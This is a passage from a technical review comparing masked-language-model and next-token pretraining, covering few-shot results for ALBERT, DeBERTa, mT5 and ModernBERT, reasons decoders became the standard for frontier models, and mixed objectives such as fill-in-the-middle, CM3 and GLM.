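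Schick and Schütze compared GPT-3 with ALBERT, a masked model with 223 million parameters, on SuperGLUE. GPT-3 received 32 worked examples in its prompt, while ALBERT was trained on 32 examples through pattern-exploiting training, which uses patterns to turn each example into text with a gap to fill. For each pattern, they fine-tuned three copies of the model to fill the gap correctly. The copies together labelled up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and a final classifier learned from those labels. ALBERT averaged 74.1, compared with 73.2 for the largest GPT-3, which has 785 times as many parameters. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters averaged 56.2.

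This result is often cited as evidence that masked models are good at few-shot learning, but the method changes the model's weights. The gain came from combining patterns with training. ALBERT averaged 38.5 on three of the tasks without any training, 43.0 after training on the 32 examples with an ordinary classification layer, and 66.6 after training on them with patterns.

Schick and Schütze ran a better test of the objectives by training a next-token model, GPT-2, in the same way. GPT-2, which has 345 million parameters, averaged 52.0 on the three tasks. RoBERTa, a masked model of nearly the same size, averaged 63.7, and ALBERT averaged 71.8. They suspect that GPT-2 has trouble comparing two texts because it reads in one direction, but they also note that the models were pretrained on different text. Choosing a different 32 examples changed ALBERT's average by up to 5 points, which is less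 than the gap between RoBERTa and GPT-2.

### DeBERTa and the extra gaps

In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) tested whether DeBERTa, a masked model with 1.5 billion parameters, was capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from worked examples in the prompt. He prompted the model on the tests used to evaluate GPT-3, without fine-tuning it.

A masked model can generate text by filling a gap after the prompt, adding the predicted word to the prompt, and repeating. DeBERTa always had an end marker after its text in pretraining, so with only one gap before that marker, it tends to predict whatever ends a text, such as a full stop. Samuel therefore inserted three gaps and kept only the first prediction. Given "The early bird catches the (gap) (gap) (gap)", the model fills the first gap with "worm", and the next input is "The early bird catches the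 worm (gap) (gap) (gap)". In German-to-English translation with one example in the prompt, three gaps scored 23.7 and two scored 22.4 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. An older method that repeatedly resamples words in random positions scored 2.6 at best.

Scoring given answers needed a similar fix. Hiding one token at a time overrates long words, because the model can guess each hidden piece from the rest of the word. With this method, DeBERTa rated "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which it splits into nine pieces, as more likely than "super". Samuel therefore hid the next two tokens along with each scored token, which raised accuracy on ReCoRD from 80.9 to 87.1. Scoring strictly from left to right gave 77.2.

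The table compares DeBERTa with a GPT-3 of 1.3 billion parameters, each with one example in the prompt.

| Type of task | DeBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Completing texts and resolving pronouns | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Commonsense and science questions with given answers | 52.7 | 53.3 |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 7.3 | 13.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 13.8 | 20.4 |

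(The GPT-3 translation figure is the average of the paper's six scores; the paper itself prints 18.8.)

DeBERTa also improved with size much as GPT-3 did. Its SuperGLUE score rose from 51.1 at 0.1 billion parameters to 68.4 at 1.5 billion. Translation from German barely worked at 0.4 billion parameters (4.6) and worked fairly well at 0.9 billion (20.0). DeBERTa did worse with more than about eight examples in the prompt, probably because it had trained on texts of at most 512 tokens.

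DeBERTa and GPT-3 differ in more than their training objective. DeBERTa processed about 1 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used more than three times as much computation, which favours DeBERTa in every row. Its training text was a smaller, cleaner English collection, which Samuel thinks explains part of its poor translation. He reused GPT-3's prompts for every task except translation, and this choice, if anything, favours GPT-3.

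The decoder was far ahead on factual questions in both Ettin's matched pairs and Samuel's comparison. On HellaSwag, Ettin's decoder won by about 10 points, but in Samuel's comparison DeBERTa beat GPT-3 by 9. DeBERTa's extra computation or the scoring method may explain the difference. Ettin's encoders filled gaps strictly from left to right, a method that lowered DeBERTa's ReCoRD score by 10 points.

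#### Span corruption, one word at a time

Models trained with span corruption need a similar trick. Patel, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners*, prompted mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 3.7 billion parameters, to translate by filling a gap at the end of the prompt. It usually translated only the start of the sentence, so they kept the first word of each output, added it to the prompt and ran the model again. With two examples in the prompt, this raised the BLEU score for English-to-Russian translation from 1.9 to 20.1. Keeping each whole output instead gave only 9.3, because quality fell after the first word.

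mT5 matched GPT-3 and XGLM, a multilingual next-token model, on average across 182 language pairs, with about half as many parameters and a sixteenth as many examples. It did better on pairs with a less common language and slightly worse on the rest. Masking alone is therefore unlikely to explain DeBERTa's weak translation.

#### A single gap for every answer

In *It's All in The [MASK]*, Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) trained ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters, further on 20 million instruction examples with single-token answers. Multiple-choice questions label their options A, B, C and D, and the model fills one masked position with a letter.

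After instruction training, ModernBERT, a masked model, scored 43.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which guessing scores 25. SmolLM2 and Qwen2, next-token models of similar size, scored 35.8 and 33.7, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 45.8. The SmolLM2 and Qwen2 scores come from other publications, so differences in prompts or instruction training may account for part of the gap. RoBERTa scored only 33.1 after the same instruction training as ModernBERT, which Clavié and colleagues attribute mainly to ModernBERT's larger and more varied training text. Tests of older encoders may therefore underestimate how well masked models work with prompts.

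### The theory of learning from examples

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two objectives have the same kind of error guarantee when a model learns from examples in its prompt. In the paper's setting, a task is a rule that links inputs to labels, and a prompt contains solved examples and one new input. The masked objective hides one label and predicts it from all the other examples, while the next-token objective predicts each label from the examples before it.

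Suppose a model trains on T tasks with N examples each and later sees k examples of a new task. For both objectives, the expected amount by which its error exceeds that of the best model in the same class is at most of the order of

$$T^{-1/s} + N^{-1/d} + k^{-1/d} + N^{-1}$$

Here s measures how varied the tasks are, and d is how many numbers represent one input and its label. More tasks, more examples per task and longer prompts reduce the limit, but more pretraining does not remove the term in k.

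The proof depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the examples are independent and that their order carries no information, unlike the words of a text. It also assumes that training finds the best possible model in the class, and that similar sets of examples always lead to similar predictions. The masked objective hides exactly one label at a time, whereas BERT hides 15% of tokens at random.

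The formula is an upper limit, so the actual errors under the two objectives could still differ a lot. The limit also falls very slowly as the number of examples grows. For inputs of 20 numbers and a one-number label, d is 21, and halving the term in k takes about two million times as many examples. Liu and colleagues show that the rates improve if the data vary in only a few dimensions.

For more direct evidence, they trained a bidirectional encoder and a GPT-2-style causal network from scratch on synthetic tasks, such as predicting a number y that depends on 20 other numbers through an unknown linear rule. The two models had nearly the same error on linear rules, with or without noisy labels, and on decision trees and small neural networks. However, each answer was a single number filling one gap, so the experiments did not test the longer answers that masked models struggle with.

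### Ability or convenience?

When the task is to choose among short answers, the causal model's advantage is mostly that it is easier to prompt. The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. Before multitask fine-tuning, their encoder-decoder trained with span corruption scored 34.6 on the 30 tasks, and their causal next-token model scored 42.4. After the same fine-tuning, both scored 49.0. If the span-corruption model had lacked the ability to do the tasks, the gap would probably not have closed so quickly. Patel and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that a T5 model trained only on span corruption has never seen text without placeholders, so an ordinary prompt is unfamiliar input. In the comparison by Artetxe and colleagues, the two objectives were also about equal on MNLI when the prompt gave the masked model a gap to fill.

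Masked models seem to have a real disadvantage in recalling facts. Samuel suggests that during training a masked model can often work out a hidden fact from the surrounding words, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the gap also appears in Ettin's matched pairs.

For longer answers, the main obstacle to using a masked model is the amount of computation. A program can store a causal model's vectors for earlier words and process only the newest word at each step. With bidirectional attention, the program has to recompute all the vectors each time. To write 100 tokens after a 900-token prompt, a causal model processes about 1,000 positions, while DeBERTa with Samuel's method processes about 95,000. Choosing among four answers of five tokens each takes four runs with a causal model and 20 with DeBERTa. If every answer is a single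 token, as in Clavié and colleagues' tests, a masked model needs only one run.

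## Why did next-token prediction become the standard for frontier models?

Next-token prediction became the standard mainly because it produces models that can write, and because OpenAI scaled it up first. Comparisons of representations had little to do with it. In 2019 and 2020, when the field changed course, masked models scored higher after fine-tuning, and the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers acknowledged this. Several of the reasons people now give appeared years later, and some of them are arguments for causal attention or text output more than for next-token prediction itself.

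### GPT-2 and tasks written as text

OpenAI published GPT-2 in February 2019, four months after BERT. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted one system that could do many tasks. They estimated that training it on labelled data might take hundreds or thousands of datasets, but the two most ambitious projects had used 10 and 17. They suspected that web pages already contained enough demonstrations of these tasks.

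Their argument starts by writing a task as ordinary text. A translation exercise becomes an instruction, "translate to French", then an input, "good morning", then an answer, "bonjour". The next-token loss on this text has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{instruction, input}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \;-\; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

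The second sum is the loss that a supervised translation system minimizes. On average, each term is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so a model that minimizes the whole loss also minimizes the translation part. Supervised training therefore uses the same objective on fewer positions.

This holds for a perfect model, and Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy". In their preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

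Unlike next-token prediction, BERT's objective almost never requires a model to produce a whole answer from the question alone. If 15% of tokens are hidden at random, the chance that every token of a ten-token answer is hidden is about six in a billion.

Radford and colleagues trained four models on WebText, about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The table shows how the models did without fine-tuning. In the Children's Book Test, a model picks the missing name in a story from ten candidates.

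| Parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Missing names, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 37.5 | 83.4 |
| 345 million | 26.4 | 87.1 |
| 762 million | 22.1 | 88.0 |
| 1,542 million | 17.5 | 89.1 |

The largest model, GPT-2, scored 55 F1 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. Other results were poor. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of real Google questions correctly from memory. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 BLEU, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Radford and colleagues wrote that its performance without fine-tuning was still far from usable.

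"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, describes plans to fine-tune the model on GLUE, but says it is unclear whether more data and a larger model could make up for the weakness of one-directional representations that BERT had shown. It argues for next-token prediction because a single objective might cover every task, and leaves open whether that objective gives better representations.

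### Scaling both kinds of model at NVIDIA

In 2019, a network with several billion parameters did not fit in the memory of one GPU. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) describes how NVIDIA solved this by splitting the weight matrices inside each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU computes its share, and the GPUs add up their partial results before the next step. This works for encoders and decoders alike, and NVIDIA used it to train a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters and a BERT-style model with 3.9 billion.

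BERT models at first performed worse as they grew because of where the design placed layer normalization, the step that rescales a layer's vectors. After Shoeybi and colleagues rearranged layer normalization and the residual connections, scores on downstream tasks rose steadily with size. OpenAI had already moved layer normalization when it designed GPT-2, so decoders may have avoided the problem.

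The decoder reached a record perplexity of 10.8 on Wikipedia text, down from 15.8, and the encoder answered a record 90.9% of the RACE exam questions correctly, up from 89.4%. The encoder was more than eleven times the size of the larger BERT model. Masked models could therefore be scaled up in 2019, although a team that simply enlarged the original BERT might have concluded otherwise.

### T5 and one format for every task

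BERT needs a new output layer for each task, such as one with three outputs for the three MNLI labels. T5, published in October 2019, needs no task-specific layers because it treats every task as text in and text out. For example, the input "translate English to German: That is good." has the target "Das ist gut." For MNLI, the target is the word "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Even a similarity score becomes a string, such as "3.8".

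When every task is framed as generating text from text, one network can learn all the tasks with one loss and one way of producing answers. The T5 researchers achieved this without next-token pretraining. They built a model with 11 billion parameters using span corruption, which had beaten the language-modeling objective in their own tests.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how next-token loss changes with scale. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data and training time are not the limit, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N as

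$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and tokenizer. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar formulas hold for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with 0.050. Ten times the computation, well spent, therefore lowers the loss by about 11%.

These gains are small but predictable. If the formula held beyond the measured range, a model with 175 billion parameters would have a loss about 30% lower than GPT-2's, given enough data. Design details mattered little by comparison. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, also fell along with the loss on the training distribution.

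Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained decoders, with some LSTMs and another recurrent design for comparison, and used next-token loss as their main measure throughout. According to *The Objective Wars*, the result shifted the field's attention from the choice of objective to the number of parameters and tokens. OpenAI could now estimate how much a larger next-token model would improve before paying to train it, and no comparable estimate existed for masked models.

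GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) reported that the model could often do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with examples.

Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that the lack of bidirectionality might explain this and other weak results, especially on tasks that require comparing two texts or rereading a long passage to give a short answer. They had tested only next-token models, they explained, because sampling text from them and computing its probability are simple. They guessed that a bidirectional model of the same size would do better than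 GPT-3 after fine-tuning, and called building one a promising direction for research.

### Instruction tuning and chat

From 2021, researchers fine-tuned language models on large collections of tasks written as instructions, so users could get an answer without imitating the style of a web page. OpenAI then added a stage in which people ranked the model's answers and reinforcement learning made the preferred kinds of answer more likely. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same sequence of next-token pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

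Chat required models to write long, open-ended answers, which ruled out BERT-style encoders in practice but not masked pretraining. For example, Google trained Flan-T5 on about a trillion tokens of span corruption, then on 100 billion tokens of prefix language modeling, and then on instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version scored above 55 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Six proposed reasons

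People have offered at least six explanations for the switch to next-token prediction. They appeared at different times, and each supports a different part of the modern design.

| Proposed reason | When someone first gave it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One interface for all tasks | GPT-2 and T5, 2019 | text output |
| Open-ended generation | GPT-2, 2019; GPT-3, 2020 | a decoder that writes token by token |
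| A loss that can be tracked across scales | scaling laws, 2020 | one comparable loss |
| More learning signal per unit of compute | ELECTRA, 2020, as a criticism of BERT; 2024, to explain the switch | a loss on most positions |
| Caching | 2024, to explain the switch | causal attention while writing |
| Reinforcement learning on sampled text | after the switch | easy sampling and exact probabilities |

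The first reason, a single text-to-text interface for every task, was influential and explains why BERT's separate output layers lost their appeal. But it doesn't settle the choice of objective, because T5 had the same interface and was trained with span corruption. Generation is a stronger reason. Radford and colleagues noted in 2019 that next-token models make it easy both to sample text and to estimate its probability. But an encoder-decoder trained on span corruption also generates text token by token.

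#### Caching, step by step

Caching is the main reason that writing with causal attention is cheap. In each layer, attention turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it may use, converts the results into weights, and adds up the values with those weights. Suppose a decoder continues "The early bird":

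1. The decoder processes the three words once. In every layer, the program stores the key and value of each word.
2. The final vector at "bird" gives the probabilities for the next word, and the program picks "catches".
3. The program gives the decoder only the new word. In each layer, the decoder compares the query for "catches" with the three stored keys and its own, and adds up the four values.
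4. The final vector at "catches" gives the next word, "the". The program stores the keys and values for "catches" and repeats the process.

The stored results stay correct because causal attention stops earlier positions from using later ones, so adding "catches" can't change the results at "The", "early" or "bird".

With bidirectional attention, each new word can change the vectors at all earlier positions. When "catches" is added after "bird", for example, the first layer's output at "bird" changes, and so do the keys and values computed from it in every later layer. The program therefore has to rerun the model on the whole sequence for each new word.

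Without a cache, the number of comparisons per layer needed to write n tokens grows on the order of n³ rather than n². Writing 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per layer with a cache and about 334 million without one, or 667 times as many. The cache uses memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of layers.

#### Next-token prediction with an encoder

In *ENTP*, Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2025) asked whether decoders would still be the best choice if computation were unlimited. They trained encoders to predict each token by applying bidirectional attention to all the earlier tokens, repeating the whole computation for each prediction. The objective is the same as a decoder's, so the comparison isolates the effect of the attention pattern.

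A single-layer encoder and a single-layer decoder provably give the same next-token predictions, because the last position can use all the others in both. With more layers, an encoder can approximate anything a decoder computes if its vectors are slightly longer, but a decoder doesn't appear able to do the same for an encoder. The evidence for this difference comes from an invented task called Count3, and the proof relies on an unproven but plausible conjecture about how much computation the task needs.

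In Count3, the model extends a sequence of length n by counting the pairs of numbers whose sum, added to the last number, is divisible by n. The next number is the remainder when that count is divided by n. In the sequence 1, 1, 3, 2, n is 4 and the last number is 2, so a pair counts if it adds up to 2 or 6. There are five such pairs, counting order and allowing a number to pair with itself, so the next number is 1. Because n changes at each step, a decoder can't reuse much of what it stored earlier.

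A small encoder learned to continue these sequences almost perfectly, while a decoder and a prefix model of the same size failed. A fine-tuned BERT also learned the task, but Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o struggled after fine-tuning. The limitation applies only when the decoder must answer immediately. A decoder can also solve the task if it first writes out intermediate steps, whose number grows with the length of the sequence. Today's reasoning models routinely write such steps.

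On ordinary text, the gain was small. Ewer and colleagues trained both kinds of model on an open copy of WebText, with two runs each:

| Test | Decoder | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen text | 110.0 | 103.8 |
| Errors in resolving pronouns | 43.5% | 38.0% |
| Errors in identifying family relationships, after fine-tuning | 0.9% | 0.5% |

A perplexity above 100 is very high (GPT-2 reached 17.5 on Wikipedia text), so these results are weak evidence about large models. They suggest that causal attention slightly worsens next-word prediction. Developers accept this because the alternative is hundreds of times slower on long texts, and Ewer and colleagues agree that their method is too inefficient to deploy.

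Caching therefore explains why frontier models use causal attention to generate text, but it explains less about the choice of pretraining objective. Whichever objective the developer chose, the encoder in an encoder-decoder runs once per input and the decoder can use a cache.

#### Signal per unit of compute

Next-token training computes a loss at every position, while masked training usually computes one at only 15% to 40% of them. How well the evidence supports this as a reason next-token prediction became standard depends on what the model is for. In matched experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, next-token models had better representations early in training, but masked models finished with better ones after the same computation.

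The argument works better for text prediction. Artetxe and colleagues found that a prefix model, which makes fewer predictions per text, did slightly worse than an ordinary decoder even at continuing a given opening. Wasted training signal would also matter more in a run that takes months than in one that takes days. But nobody seems to have given this argument as a reason for choosing next-token prediction when GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared. Clark and colleagues used it in 2020 to argue for ELECTRA, which keeps bidirectional attention.

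#### A loss that engineers can track

A next-token model's loss on unseen text directly measures how well it predicts that text. Radford and colleagues divided this loss by the number of words or characters to compare models that split text into different tokens. A masked model's loss also depends on the masking ratio, and Wettig and colleagues found that the loss was a poor guide to scores after fine-tuning. Engineers could still keep the ratio constant and track a masked loss across model sizes, so the scaling laws gave next-token prediction more of an early lead than a permanent advantage.

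OpenAI has relied on this measure ever since. It said in 2023 that much of the GPT-4 project had gone into a training system that behaved predictably across scales. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes team members who said the GPT approach has two defining features, that test loss is predictable and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. They tested models on OpenAI's own code, which they knew was not on the internet.

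In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity, the figure on OpenAI's chart, is the average next-token loss.

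OpenAI has published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Perplexity itself therefore fell by about 2% a year, then by about 14% a year.

Perplexity reflects only pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, so most of the progress between them came from later training. Scores also vary with the tokenizer and the data, and OpenAI's held-out set is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimates that when base-model perplexity stays the same, open reasoning models' scores on a broad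 index of benchmarks still rise about half as fast as those of the leading open models.

#### Reinforcement learning on sampled text

Reinforcement learning needs a model that can try things. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, a person or program gives it a reward r, and training changes the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. In its simplest form, the update follows the direction

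$$r(y)\,\sum_{t} \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here ∇ stands for the change in each weight that would raise the probability most. A next-token model suits this method well because it samples the answer from the same probabilities that appear in the formula, caching reduces the computation needed for sampling, and one run of the model gives all the terms. BERT has no single probability for a whole answer, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

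Suitability for reinforcement learning has become a more important reason over time, because reinforcement learning produced today's reasoning models. It can't explain much of the choice made in 2019 and 2020, though it may have been part of the motive for scaling. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* quotes Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 and scaling-law papers who now runs Anthropic, as saying that the whole reason for scaling was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". That would explain why OpenAI wanted bigger models, but not why it chose next-token prediction, since a T5-style model can also sample answers and compute their probabilities. Reinforcement learning therefore favours any model that writes token by token, including T5-style ones.

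### Tay's and Chung's accounts

In *What happened to BERT & T5?* (2024), Yi Tay, who worked at Google Brain before co-founding the AI company Reka, argues that BERT-style models disappeared from the frontier because researchers moved from fine-tuning a model for each task to training one model for all of them, mostly between 2018 and 2021. BERT's task-specific layers made that awkward. Researchers who still wanted to train by filling gaps could use T5, and they found that its encoder on its own was about as good as BERT. In his view, BERT was replaced by a more flexible model that was also trained by denoising (restoring corrupted text), not because denoising had failed.

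Tay recommends denoising only as a supplement to next-token prediction, because it computes a loss on few tokens and its rearranged inputs make prompting with examples awkward. He also thinks that bidirectional attention helps a lot in small models and becomes optional in large ones, though he says this is mostly anecdotal. The controlled evidence doesn't clearly support this view. In the study by Artetxe and colleagues, the masked model's lead after fine-tuning was 2.4 points at 6.7 billion parameters, as large as at any smaller size. The question remains open for models of 100 billion parameters or more.

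Hyung Won Chung, who led Google's work on instruction-tuning T5, has a more general explanation, which *the bitter transformer lesson* (2024) sets out with slides from one of his talks. When computation is scarce, building assumptions into a model helps it learn. As computation gets cheaper, the same assumptions hold the model back, and simpler models overtake it. BERT is built on the assumption that the output is one of a few labels, and an encoder-decoder on the assumption that input and output differ and need separate weights. A decoder drops both assumptions by processing the input and output as one sequence with the same weights.

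The essay adds that next-token prediction combines many tasks. In "The Eiffel Tower stands 324 meters tall in Paris, France", predicting "324" requires a specific fact, "meters" requires knowledge of units, and "tall" requires grammar. This is also true of masked prediction, since a model has to learn the same things to fill in those words when they are hidden.

The claim that decoders make fewer assumptions also has a weakness, because causal attention is itself a restriction that stops earlier words from using later ones. The results of Ewer and colleagues suggest that removing this restriction improves prediction, but developers keep it to save computation. Chung's argument therefore explains the decline of task-specific layers and separate encoders better than it explains the choice between causal and bidirectional attention.

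Tay mentions a related problem with prefix models, which use bidirectional attention on the prompt. Each new message in a conversation becomes part of the prompt, so a program that treats the whole history as the prefix must reprocess all of it at every turn. Tay believes developers can work around this.

### The very large masked models that nobody trained

Next-token prediction may also have become standard partly because it had no masked competitor of similar size. Tay notes that there are no very large BERT-style models. In the published comparisons, NVIDIA's encoder had 3.9 billion parameters in 2019, and the largest masked model of Artetxe and colleagues had 6.7 billion in 2022, while GPT-3 was 26 times larger than the latter. Brown and colleagues had suggested building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size, but most of the money went into larger decoders.

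The success of next-token prediction then reinforced itself. Weller and colleagues observe that as encoders became less popular, developers did little new work on them, so many people who needed an encoder were still using models from 2019. Meanwhile, decoders got more data, better training recipes and faster software. By the time anyone compared the two objectives carefully at scale, developers would have had to give up these advantages to switch.

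BigScience is a partial exception, because it chose a design after Wang and colleagues had tested six. The causal next-token decoder did best straight after pretraining, while the larger encoder-decoder trained on span corruption did best after multitask fine-tuning. BigScience built the decoder, which was reasonable, but the choice depended on which stage of training the project cared about, and most developers now release models only after fine-tuning them.

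Timing and investment probably don't explain everything, however. A BERT with 175 billion parameters might have been the best text classifier of 2020, but it would have had to recompute the whole text for each word it wrote, so nobody could have built a practical chatbot on it. The missing experiment matters more for T5-style models, which can write efficiently, and for whether large decoders would learn better if part of their pretraining used masking.

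### Encoders outside the frontier

Encoders stayed in wide use, mainly for classification, search and fast processing on small devices. According to Weller and colleagues, BERT-base had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, more than six years after its release. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, but the figure suggests that a lot of software still depends on BERT.

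Unlike a chatbot, a spam filter or search engine processes each text once and outputs a label or a vector. It doesn't generate text, so a cache wouldn't help, and a developer can use bidirectional attention without extra computation.

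## What happens when both objectives are mixed in one generative model?

A causal model can learn to fill gaps without getting worse at continuing text. Whether it gets worse depends on how the training program hides text. Hiding one long stretch per document left next-token prediction as good as before, while hiding scattered words raised perplexity by about 5%. Mixed objectives have also improved the fine-tuned scores of Google's decoders by 2 to 3 points, though some of those decoders used a different attention pattern too.

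### Moving the gap to the end

An ordinary decoder can't use the words after a gap to fill it, because it reaches the gap first. The usual remedy, used in CM3, is to move the hidden stretch to the end of the text, which changes the data but not the network.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, worked out a recipe for this at OpenAI. They cut a document at two random places and swap the last two pieces, with a marker in front of each. If the pieces of "The early bird catches the worm" are "The early", "bird catches" and "the worm", the model receives "The early", then "the worm", then "bird catches", then an end marker. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss on every piece. The chain rule works in any order, so the model still gives the document an exact probability:

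$$p(\text{prefix}) \times p(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}) \times p(\text{middle} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix})$$

This resembles XLNet's random orders, except that it reorders three blocks instead of single words. Bavarian and colleagues found that the total loss on a document was higher in the new order than in the natural one. The middle became easier to predict, but the suffix became harder because the model had to predict it without the middle as context.

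### Fill-in-the-middle training at no cost

One study trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. For both code and natural language, it trained one model of each size on ordinary text only and another with half of its documents rearranged. The two kinds had the same loss on ordinary text, and their scores on reading, commonsense and programming tests matched within error. In a further test at one size, rearranging up to 90% of documents did not visibly raise the loss on ordinary text, but rearranging all of them did.

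Bavarian and colleagues explain this by noting that the rearrangement turns one document into three shorter ones. The model still predicts nearly every token from those before it, so it gets as much next-token training as before.

To measure gap-filling, they removed part of a working program, had the model fill the gap and ran the program's tests. The way they chose gaps in training made a large difference:

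| Gaps in training | One missing line, % solved | Several missing lines | Random gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lines | 58.6 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| Whole tokens | 54.8 | 24.2 | 10.2 |
| Any run of characters | 55.7 | 25.0 | 32.1 |

Only the third model was trained on gaps that split a token, which can occur when a programmer's cursor is in the middle of a word. Such differences in performance barely showed in the loss. Raising the share of rearranged documents from 50% to 90% left the loss on gaps almost unchanged but increased the share of random gaps solved from 37.9% to 42.0%.

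Bavarian and colleagues also tried adding infilling after pretraining, by fine-tuning a model trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in 16 ways. Only one version caught up with a model that had learned both tasks from the start, and it needed another 50 billion tokens, with 90% of the documents rearranged and the full pretraining learning rate. They suspect that the network's attention patterns become hard to change during ordinary pretraining. Ettin's decoders may have had a similar problem, since they still trailed Ettin's encoders on MNLI after 50 billion tokens of masked training.

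### Long gaps and scattered gaps

Artetxe and colleagues seem to contradict this. They also moved hidden words to the end and trained on 100 billion tokens, but their mixed causal model's perplexity was about 5% higher than that of a pure next-token model.

One difference is that fill-in-the-middle training removes a single stretch of text, while Artetxe and colleagues hid about 15% of the tokens in scattered places. Fill-in-the-middle splits a 1,000-token document into three pieces that average 333 tokens. With scattered hiding, if each token is equally likely to be hidden, the remaining runs average only about seven tokens. For example, hiding "early" and "worm" in "The early bird catches the worm" leaves "The bird catches the", so the model has to predict "bird" right after "The", where the original has "early". This would happen more than 100 times in 1,000 tokens, and the model can't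 know in advance when a word is missing.

The two methods also keep different amounts of next-token training. Bavarian and colleagues computed the loss on all three pieces, which their early experiments suggested was crucial, and they left half of their documents in the natural order. In the mixed model, the hidden tokens still count towards the loss, but the network predicts them from placeholders instead of continuing from the previous word, so it has to learn a second kind of prediction.

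Mixing the two objectives therefore seems harmless when the gaps are long and there is plenty of intact text. This is an inference from two studies that also differ in other ways, and an experiment that varied only gap length would be a better test.

### CM3 and web pages

*CM3* (Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from Facebook's AI lab, hides text much as OpenAI's method does. It draws the number of gaps per document at random, and by the paper's formula about three quarters of documents have exactly one. Each gap starts and ends at random positions, so it covers about a third of the document on average. CM3 leaves the gap markers out of the loss because their random positions carry no information about the text.

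The CM3 models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, trained on web pages that included code for links and images. In these pages, an image's description comes before the image, so a left-to-right model can draw a picture from a caption but can't write a caption into the slot before the picture. Gap-filling lets CM3 do both. It scored 29.6 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the roughly 28 of OpenAI's DALL-E, which had trained on about ten times as many images. Perplexity improved steadily with size across the four CM3 models, but those curves include no other models.

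### GLM's blanks

*GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) allows bidirectional attention over the visible text. It replaces each hidden run of tokens with one placeholder, and the model then generates the hidden runs in random order, one token at a time. Each hidden token has two position numbers, one for the gap and one for its place within the gap, so the model isn't given the run's length in advance. The runs average three tokens and cover 15% of the text, and only they count towards the loss.

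On SuperGLUE, GLM scored 77.0 and a BERT of the same size 72.0, after training on the same text. Most of that lead depends on how Du and colleagues fine-tuned the models:

| Model | Fine-tuned with a classifier | Fine-tuned to fill a blank |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.0 (71.2 when they retrained it) | 73.2 |
| GLM | 70.0 | 77.0 |

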